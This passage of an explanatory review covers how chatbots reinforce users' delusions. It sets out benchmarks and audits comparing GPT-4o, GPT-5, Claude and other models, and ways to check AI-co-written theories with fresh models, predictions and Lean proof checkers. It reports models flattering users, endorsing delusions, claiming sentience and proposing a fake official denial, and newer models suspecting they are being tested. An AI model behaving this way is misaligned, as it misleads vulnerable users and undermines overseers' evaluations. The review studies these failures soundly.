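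Some of the effects that other studies attribute to flattery may therefore come from the absence of a challenge. For instance, in the part of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' work that used invented dilemmas, the non-sycophantic replies sided with the human consensus, which can mean telling people that they are in the wrong. If the absence of a challenge does explain some of the effects, the echo view is partly right about ordinary users, since agreement adds little to a belief that a neutral chatbot would have left alone. But a user who talks mainly to an agreeable chatbot still misses the objections that would have made them less sure.

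Objections are also less pleasant to hear. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an objective chatbot rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. They rated an ordinary chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic ones. The number of exchanges hardly differed between the chatbots.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the longest of these experiments, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot began each new one without access to any theory it had discussed before.

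They did find that people with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and the conversations were about careers and relationships, not cosmology. But the known spirals tended to end because of something outside the chat, and a user who finds other people less satisfying to talk to may be slower to mention the theory to them.

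## How do recent models compare, and does a longer conversation make them worse?

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o and other models from 2025, and companies have since replaced nearly all of them. To compare newer models, researchers need to put each one in the same situation. They either have another model play the user or take a real conversation and ask each model to write the next reply.

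### Simulated users and real transcripts

A simulated user can respond to what the tested model says. If the model objects to a theory, for example, the simulated user can answer the objection or drop the theory, and the model then continues from its own earlier replies. But the results depend on the simulated user's character. Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech published in August 2025, consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the Chinese model Kimi K2 plays an open-minded "seeker" who is quick to trust. Its instructions are to write in lowercase, to latch on to ideas it likes, and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking but not to start it itself.

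A model's ranking can change with the character of the simulated user. In *AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation* (2025), Tim Hua reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly with Paech's seeker but quite well with the simulated users Hua wrote. He concluded that the model was susceptible to the seeker's type of personality but not to the others.

Simulated users also do things that no person could. One told GPT-5 that they were calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then at the hospital, and kept typing throughout. GPT-5 responded positively and didn't seem to notice anything odd.

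Replaying a real transcript avoids this problem, because a real person wrote every user message for their own reasons. But that person can't react to the tested model's reply, so its effect on them is unknown. The transcript also contains another chatbot's replies, which the tested model receives as if it had written them. A model that would have questioned the theory on the first evening may be tested only after another model has spent three weeks building on it.

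### What changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5

Spiral-Bench uses GPT-5 to assess nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy, claims of consciousness and reinforcement of delusions. In the first results, GPT-5 itself and o3, an older OpenAI model, scored over 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 (higher is safer). *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 structured scenarios of 12 turns and found that all tended to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them.

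*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton, examines whether the results of such tests hold for the product people use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets a program send it text. The Princeton team tried 14 of Paech's opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the API and the ChatGPT website for each model. On the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

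Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours, giving each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The score is the total strength divided by the number of replies. A reply with one mild and one strong instance of flattery therefore adds 4 to the total for sycophancy.

| Average per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
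| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

On the website, GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's. The figure for reinforcing a delusion is especially relevant to co-written texts because the graders also counted replies that introduced pseudoscience. This comes closer to measuring elaboration than any of the 28 codes in the chat-log study. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about mislabelled vials, "just as a thought experiment". After drafting it, GPT-4o wrote that the memo read like a real leak and proposed adding a fake official denial.

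Sycophancy fell by only about half. Kirgis and colleagues write that GPT-5 was sycophantic on almost every turn, but its score of 0.78 doesn't quite show this, because it could come from mild flattery in 78% of replies or strong flattery in 26%. The two human graders also agreed poorly about sycophancy, with a correlation of only 0.21.

GPT-5's improvement may also be smaller for theories than for other subjects. It behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual exploration than in conversations about conspiracies or mania. This result is tentative and needs further testing, because only a few of the 14 opening messages were exploratory, such as one about what the brain's magnetic fields might be for.

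#### The website, the API and the date

GPT-4o's harmful score was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved slightly more harmfully on the website, but the difference was too small to mean much. The website can add a system prompt, safety filters and other layers to the model, and the audit does not show which of them mattered. *Syco-bench* isolates the effect of the system prompt by testing models with and without the one from the company's web interface. One of its four sycophancy tests measures whether a model plays along with delusional statements.

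Results from the same API can change within two months. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results from early October 2025 with Paech's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the judge. In August, the chat version of GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, so a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the reversal. OpenAI states that this API points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the company had probably updated the model without changing its name.

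### How DelusionEval works

In the newest large comparison, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from 18 people whose chat logs they already had. They cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and selected 589 windows in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love.

Suppose a window begins with a user message U₁, the original reply A₁ and a second user message U₂. The tested model first receives only U₁ and writes a reply. It then receives U₁, A₁ and U₂ and writes another. The researchers score both replies but never add them to the conversation, because U₂ responds to A₁. If A₁ introduced the Chronal Constant and U₂ asks for its value, replacing A₁ with an objection would make the user appear to ignore the objection. Using the original replies also means that every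 model receives the same text.

GPT-5.1 judged each new reply together with the messages before it, using the same instructions and thresholds as the judge in the chat-log study. On replies that people had also labelled, it agreed with the human majority about 80% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.509. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as the models that did best. Repeating the comparison with another company's judge would show whether GPT-5.1 favours replies that resemble its own.

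#### Results for the delusional behaviours

The delusional category covers four of the 16 behaviours: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming an ability the chatbot lacks, and bringing in metaphysical themes. The table gives the rate for the whole category and for three of these behaviours. The two figures marked "about" are simple averages of the four separate rates.

| Source of the replies | Whole category | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Metaphysical themes |
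|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 85.4% | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 66.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 59.8% | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 47% | 32.1% | 50.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 18.5% | 18.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 28% | 12.3% | 27.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 13.9% | 41.1% |

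GPT-5.4's 15.6% figure overstates how poorly it did, because most of it comes from metaphysical themes, which a chatbot can discuss without claiming anything false. The model endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of its replies. It discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the replies where this was called for, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts.

Other models still elaborated freely. In one window, the user had written only "Of course", and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of the "Great Weave", a structure with a Core at its centre and beings called Architects, who keep the multiverse connected.

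#### Why the original transcripts score so high

Comparing GPT-5.4's 15.6% with the original 86.2% would exaggerate the progress, because the researchers chose windows where the original chatbot behaved badly. For each behaviour, they started with the tenth of windows where it was most frequent, lowered the threshold if they needed more, and checked the candidates by hand. The original chatbot endorsed a delusion in 85.4% of its messages in the selected windows, compared with 29.4% in the full logs.

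If a model's worst responses are selected and it answers the same messages again, it will usually do better. Similarly, if someone throws a hundred dice and rethrows the sixes, most will show something else, although the dice haven't changed. Some of GPT-4o's drop from 86.2% to 50.3% must come from this effect. But about a quarter of the selected windows came from an unknown model, and the rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the updates of the following spring. The original chatbot may also have had a system prompt or memories that the test leaves out. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate how often real products behave this way.

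GPT-4o's rerun is the fairer baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4's rate in the delusional category was about 35 percentage points lower than the rerun's. This comparison still slightly disadvantages GPT-4o, because most of the windows come from conversations where GPT-4o itself had gone wrong. Windows from a spiral with Gemini might be harder for Gemini.

### Size, release date and reasoning

Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 mini's rate in the delusional category was 11.2%, lower than both the full GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano (18.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64.1% versus 56.0%).

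One pair of replies suggests a reason, which is that a more capable model may be better at continuing the character it finds in the text. When a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense. The full model replied that "that may be the most important thing anyone has said to me", which was better written but a worse answer. A low rate doesn't always mean good judgement, though. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had a rate of about 13% in the delusional category but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies.

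Newer models did not improve steadily either. OpenAI's rate rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (61.9% against 47.7%). How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how recent the model is. These comparisons between models from the same company are fairly robust, since leaving out any one of the 18 participants did not reverse any of the comparisons the researchers highlighted.

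More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4's rate in the delusional category was 2.6 points lower with reasoning set to high, which could be chance. The large Qwen model's reasoning helps explain why. In one case, Qwen treated the conversation as fiction, though the user apparently did not. The user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth. Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. It then told the user that this was the mission it had been born for.

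### Does length make a model worse?

In the Princeton audit, whether longer conversations made a model worse depended on the model. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns but differed widely in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 rarely suggested it at first and did so most often near the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had calmed the user for the first five turns and then, after about the seventh, "switched and started to escalate rapidly". A test that stopped after three replies would have missed much of the difference between the two models.

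But twenty turns is short compared with the conversations in these cases. To test the effect of more text, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 extra messages from the same conversation, placed immediately before the window. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases, compared with 30.0% without them.

More text usually also contains more delusional replies for the model to imitate. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the equation

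y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of additional messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that show the same behaviour. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same.

| Behaviour | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship (love, friendship, a unique bond) | about +6 points |
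| Delusional | about +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | not distinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating harm | not distinguishable from zero |

These effects are real but modest. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the delusional category is almost nine times as large as the effect of 100 messages. The effects could add up over thousands of messages, but the equation assumes that each additional hundred has the same effect, and nobody has tested whether that holds beyond 400 messages.

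Additional messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. This fits the difference between flattery and accepting a frame, since a chatbot can praise an idea as soon as it reads it, whereas a shared past or a cosmology takes time to build up. Even without additional messages, GPT-5.4 affirmed the user in 61.7% of its replies in the windows chosen for sycophancy.

The chat logs left open whether romance prolongs conversations or long conversations lead to romance. The replay result for relationship behaviour helps with this question, because GPT-5.4 became more affectionate when it had more of the conversation to read, even though the user's latest message was the same. So a long history can make the chatbot more romantic, though romance may also keep the user talking.

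#### Reasons for caution

The set of windows changes across the lengths compared. The longest condition adds 350 earlier messages, so it includes only windows at least that far into a conversation, which may be harder cases for reasons other than length. The researchers also plotted delusional behaviour for a fixed set of windows, but the 4-point estimate comes from the changing set. The self-harm figures are less certain still, because those windows came from only six people.

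The additional text also came from people in a delusional spiral, and mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Keeping p constant removes the effect of earlier replies that show the same behaviour, but not the effect of the user's own messages or the theory they are discussing. Adding 350 messages about cooking would show how much of the effect comes from length alone. When Jain and colleagues tried unrelated conversations, two of their five models became noticeably more sycophantic.

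GPT-5's improvement over 20 turns and GPT-5.4's decline over hundreds of messages don't necessarily conflict. In the Princeton audit, GPT-5 continued from its own fairly cautious replies, while in the replay, GPT-5.4 continued from replies that a more compliant chatbot had written. Someone who started a theory with GPT-5.4 might never end up with a text like that. The replay is more like moving an old conversation to a new model, as many users had to do when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

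Longer tests are also expensive. GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the version used for the length experiments, accounted for $1,854 of the study's $3,479 bill. The published length results cover only that model, so it is unknown whether Claude, Gemini or Grok would respond the same way.

### What is known about current models?

The scores from 2025 no longer describe the leading chatbots. GPT-4o has been retired, and GPT-5's results on the same opening messages reversed between August and October 2025. DelusionEval appeared in August 2026, but it includes GPT-5.4, which dates from March, and none of today's strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Its method remains useful because researchers could apply it to any of them.

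Developers also run multi-turn tests, mostly for misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, describes conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. The card's mental health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but not delusions. Reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as calling it an academic exercise. Anthropic calls the model's ability to sustain its judgement over a long conversation "an area for improvement".

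The simulated users wanted something harmful, not agreement, so this is not a test of sycophancy. Still, a model that gives up a refusal after many turns might give up an objection to the Chronal Constant in the same way. Results also differ between the product and the API here. In the multi-turn child safety tests, the model behaved appropriately in 84% of conversations through the API and in all of them with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product.

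Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, noted some decline in its safeguards test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He wasn't worried, partly because he suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong.

Testing current models has also become harder. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. DelusionEval could easily raise this suspicion because the researchers replaced names with invented full names to protect the participants. A user in the middle of a love scene may therefore address the chatbot by first name and surname.

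## How can a sound co-written theory be told from one that is only coherent?

A user who rereads 300 pages of a co-written theory and finds no contradictions has learned very little about whether it is true. The chatbot wrote each page to follow from the earlier ones and may have explained away any contradiction the user noticed, so the pages would probably be consistent even if the first one was wrong.

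By Bayes' rule, coherence is good evidence that a theory is sound only if sound theories are coherent much more often than unsound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after three weeks of co-writing, 95% of sound theories look coherent and so do 90% of unsound ones. Coherence then multiplies the odds that a theory is sound by 95/90, or about 1.06, so a 1% chance stays at about 1%. If only 10% of unsound theories looked coherent, coherence would raise that chance to about 9%. Mathematics with fixed definitions is closer to the second case, because a false step tends to cause trouble later.

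A useful check is one that an unsound theory would probably fail. Asking the chatbot that helped write the theory is a poor check, as Allan Brooks found. Lampinen and colleagues' tests showed that a conversation could even reverse which answers on its topic a model represented as true.

### Asking a chatbot that has not read the conversation

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a guide by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, is for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot. Eggsyntax warns that many more people have been fooled than have discovered anything. The warning signs include a long chat or a memory feature, new terminology, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, experts who don't reply, and a chatbot that treats the user's doubts as a sign that the theory is valid, all of which applied to Brooks's chronoarithmics.

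The quickest test eggsyntax recommends is to open a chat with a model that has never been shown the theory, using a new account or with memory switched off. The user attaches a document with the key claims and evidence, and asks whether it is science, art or something else, whether the mathematics is correct, and how likely it is that the author has been fooled. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, since a disappointing answer is easy to dismiss.

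A fresh session removes weeks of agreement from the context window, but the document can reintroduce the same framing, as a short stretch of Brooks's conversation did in the New York Times test. A page the user has written in ordinary words is therefore safer to share than the chatbot's summary. eggsyntax warns that the new model may start to fool the user too, after a long discussion has revealed what the user wants to hear.

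The suggested prompt leaves out whose work the document is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. A user can go further and present the theory as a rival's. This removes the reason to flatter the author but may encourage the model to find fault, since people usually hope to hear that a rival is wrong. It makes sense to try both versions and take most seriously the objections that appear in both. Some objections don't depend on who is asking. For example, eggsyntax describes formulas in LessWrong's rejected posts that add quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

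A different company's model may catch an error that comes from one model's habits, but the choice of model matters. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it was too sycophantic even with the careful wording, though Gemini did help Brooks once he asked it a neutral question. A second opinion also helps less if both models make the same mistakes. If each overlooks a certain flaw 30% of the time, both overlook it 9% of the time when their errors are independent, and 30% of the time when they always fail on the same theories. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the real figure is probably in between.

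### Predictions, code and experts

Testing a prediction that could fail brings in evidence that no chatbot wrote. eggsyntax asks for a specific, quantitative hypothesis and an experiment, with the expected result and the analysis registered publicly in advance. For the theory of time as interference patterns, the user might predict that people experience déjà vu at multiples of 4.2 seconds, then ask volunteers to record when theirs occurs. If the user didn't write down a figure beforehand, they could make almost any set of recordings fit the theory.

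A successful prediction is weak evidence if the result was likely anyway. A result that would occur half the time even if the theory were wrong can at most double the odds that the theory is right, while one that would occur only once in a hundred times can multiply them by up to 100. This is why eggsyntax tells readers to test predictions that their theory makes and other theories don't.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the guide, objected that plenty of good science doesn't start from a hypothesis, such as observational studies and attempts to explain existing results. Steiner would ask instead whether the person knows the state of the art in the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that readers who had been fooled would think any exception applied to them. Another reader's comment seems to justify that fear.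 This reader felt crushed on finding that an ongoing project matched the warning signs, then half-decided that the guide didn't apply because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and kept working.

Running code outside the chat catches results that a chatbot has invented and programs that don't work. It misses programs like Brooks's, which run but don't show what the user thinks they show. The test is much stronger if someone else supplies the input. To test whether chronoarithmics could break modern encryption, a friend could have encrypted a sentence with ordinary software, kept the key, and asked Brooks to decrypt it.

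An expert can find errors that the user doesn't know how to look for, and can tell whether a correct result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As SoylentNews recounts, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in published papers. The mathematics was sound, so checking the proofs would not have shown that the solutions were already published.

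Experts have little time, though, and a 3,000-page theory takes a long time to assess. The reader who recognised their project in the guide never heard back from the experts they contacted, and decided to submit a paper so that a referee would have to evaluate it. Even if the referee found it correct, that might not be enough. One commenter who reviews conference papers says they often receive results that are correct but uninteresting, and that the referee's form usually has a box for this.

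### A proof that proved nothing

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. It was introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, earlier results, or axioms, which are assumptions the author has declared. Fluent prose therefore can't make up for a gap in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this older, "hyper-literal" kind of software with the statistical models behind chatbots.

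But a user can have a file full of Lean and still have no proof. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a thread from April 2025 in the archive of the Lean community's chat, begins with someone presenting more than 1,000 lines of code as a formalization of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function called zeta, written ζ. It states that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

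The mathematician David Loeffler answered within four hours. The final line of the file stated a claim without proving it, and the file assumed the hardest steps as axioms. The claim was also backwards. The file needed to prove that all the remaining zeros of the function have real part 1/2, but it claimed that certain numbers with real part 1/2 are zeros, which mathematicians already knew to be true of some.

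The person rebuilt the project that day. In a later version, the theorem named as a proof of the hypothesis stated only "True". Lean would accept a proof of that, because "True" is true by definition and a theorem's name doesn't affect its content. Several readers suspected that a language model had written the code. The person admitted serious mistakes but denied intending to mislead. Another reader concluded that language models were far from able to help with mathematics.

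### The Riemann hypothesis

Nineteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as Lean code without a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Alpöge's six weeks of intensive work had some things in common with Brooks's three. Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to a promising setting, but Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, he wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his admission that his account of Claude's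 parts of the argument, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Unlike Brooks, Alpöge was a professional, but someone who had read only the enthusiastic passages might have worried about both.

Nobody had to rely on those passages, because the day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to recur in the others. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran the checks on an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code.

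According to HeadTopics, a reviewer named Sutherland compiled every file and ran further checks. One checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the hard parts. He also confirmed that other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be derived from it.

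Expert reading is much slower. Mathematicians are still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. No human fully understands Alpöge's proof yet either, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the proof is already certain to be correct.

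One commenter on the LessWrong guide doubted that language models could help with novel research unless the user could have done the work alone. eggsyntax called that too strong at the time, and Alpöge's proof shows that it was wrong. The warning to would-be discoverers still applies, because a chatbot that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can also help write chronoarithmics. eggsyntax had also written that an idea's validity depends on its content and how well it matches the world, whatever produced it.

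### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture was a long-standing claim about polynomial maps, which take in a list of numbers and return another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

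In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that Claude Fable's work led to the map. The mathematician John Baez (2026) wrote it out in full:

F₁ = y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³

F₂ = 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y

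F₃ = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send that point back to all three.

A reader can check this by hand. For the second input, xy is −3/2, so xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 are both −1/2. F₁ is then 9/4 × 1/4 − 13/2 × 1/8 = 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. The other coordinates take another minute, and the determinant takes a little longer by hand or can be computed with a computer algebra program. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. Ramos and colleagues verified it the same day in Isabelle, a different proof assistant.

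These results also came from a person working with a chatbot. But someone who distrusts Claude, Alpöge and everything they wrote to each other can still check the map by hand and run the Riemann proof through a checker they choose. Nothing in Brooks's 3,000 pages could be checked without relying on the conversation, because he also needed ChatGPT to tell him what the results meant.

### What a proof checker does not settle

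The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses what the author means. The reviewers of the Riemann proof could do this with confidence because the formal statement was older than the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could change it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler, who also found the faults in the 2025 attempt, had therefore helped define what a proof would have to establish.

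Most new theories have no such independent statement, and small differences can go unnoticed. A researcher at the security company zkSecurity compared a formalization with the paper it was based on and found an added condition that one quantity be greater than zero. The condition made no practical difference there, but in a theory whose definitions nobody has fixed, an extra condition could remove the only difficult case.

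Lean also cannot check whether an assumption about the world is true. A user could define two waves, assume that time consists of them, and prove a theorem about how often their crests meet. The theorem would be correct, but it would not help explain clocks or déjà vu. If the user added one axiom setting the Chronal Constant to 4.2 and another setting it to 7, they could prove anything in Lean, including the Riemann hypothesis, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Reviewers therefore look at the list of axioms first.

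### Preprint servers, journals and forums

Nobody seems to have counted how many co-written theories reach preprint servers, the websites where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv, the main server for physics and mathematics, announced in October 2025 that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after peer review, because language models had made such papers easy to produce. The rule doesn't cover papers that claim a new theory.

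Studies of AI-assisted papers in general suggest that the old signs of careful work have become less informative. De Vaan and colleagues found that such papers cite more diverse sources, including more books, but couldn't evaluate whether the citations were appropriate. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) discusses this finding alongside a study in which specialised legal search tools gave false information or misdescribed a source 17% to 33% of the time. A long, varied bibliography may therefore show only that the author used a chatbot.

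Forums have had to protect their volunteers. LessWrong's moderators have a standard reason for rejecting posts that seem to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap". In the 2025 Lean thread, one reviewer stopped replying because the person seemed to be posting unchecked model output and leaving others to check it. A moderator then asked the person for evidence of their own attempts. The next month, in *MENTA v6*, the same reviewer read another claimed formalization related to the Riemann hypothesis and pointed to a line that marked the zeta function itself as a stub, or placeholder.

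Peer review may also become less independent of chatbots. One anonymous commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on the physics critic Peter Woit's blog, reports that a large publisher's journal used AI to generate referee reports so that it needed fewer human referees. If the practice spread, an author who submitted a theory for expert review could unknowingly receive another model's opinion.

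## When should a chatbot go along with a frame, and what has been tried to restrain it?

Most people who want a chatbot to go along with a frame have a good reason, and they are not only novelists and planners. Someone reading about karma wants to know what the doctrine implies, and a chatbot that kept noting the lack of evidence would teach it badly. New ideas also need time before they can survive objections. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, without a convincing account of what moved them, and a listener who insisted on one would have learned little else about the idea. Adults are also free to develop a private cosmology in their spare time. OpenAI is stricter about teenagers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, its rules have required ChatGPT since December 2025 to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17.

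The argument against going along with a frame is that a user can come to believe what began as play without any change in the wording, as did the participant who started with stories about cosmology. The model can also shift from playing along to presenting the ideas as true, as Gemma did in the chakras conversation.

Pollak spends much of his time reading conversations that ended very badly, but he thinks many others may be harmless or valuable. People describe them in terms of insight, awakening and even grace, and most of these people never see a psychiatrist. He calls it a big mistake to study the delusions in isolation, because the same fluency, affirmation and apparent personalisation also contribute to the good experiences. But he worries particularly about existential conversations, partly because of the research on persona drift. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard is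 more concerned about the danger. He has seen a sharp rise in cases of reinforced false beliefs and wants clear guidelines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

Former users also disagree. Allan Brooks works for a support group and is suing OpenAI. Ryan Manning, who documented his own episode, now hosts a podcast of interviews with people from the spiral communities. Pollak describes his survey of the scene as affectionate.

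### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules apply whatever anyone asks for. User-level rules apply until a user or developer explicitly overrides them. Context alone can override guidelines, so a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear.

Objectivity is a user-level rule. If a user asks for role-play or creative help, the model should comply without imposing an objective point of view. The rule against sycophancy is also user-level. Under it, the model should be "a firm sounding board" for a user's ideas rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

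OpenAI added a root rule on delusions and mania in October 2025. The model should affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress". In one example, a user writes that newscasters can read their thoughts. OpenAI recommends acknowledging that the user has noticed a strong link, then asking about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. Like testing 2-8-14 in the number puzzle, asking this could show that the belief is wrong. In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". The model should suggest rest and a conversation with someone the user trusts, without helping with the flight.

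This wording fits users in distress better than elated ones. Brooks was thrilled at first, and a model would have had to predict the curtains and the surveillance to identify chronoarithmics as a belief that might lead to distress. In August 2026 OpenAI revised the document to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which seems closer to the problem of the Chronal Constant.

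Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Its standard of honesty applies to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a part the user has set up, or when it explains a religious teaching from a believer's point of view and the context makes that clear. Claude should not flatter people or encourage a reliance that isn't in their interest. Like an actor, it can take on a voice, but its values should stay the same, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

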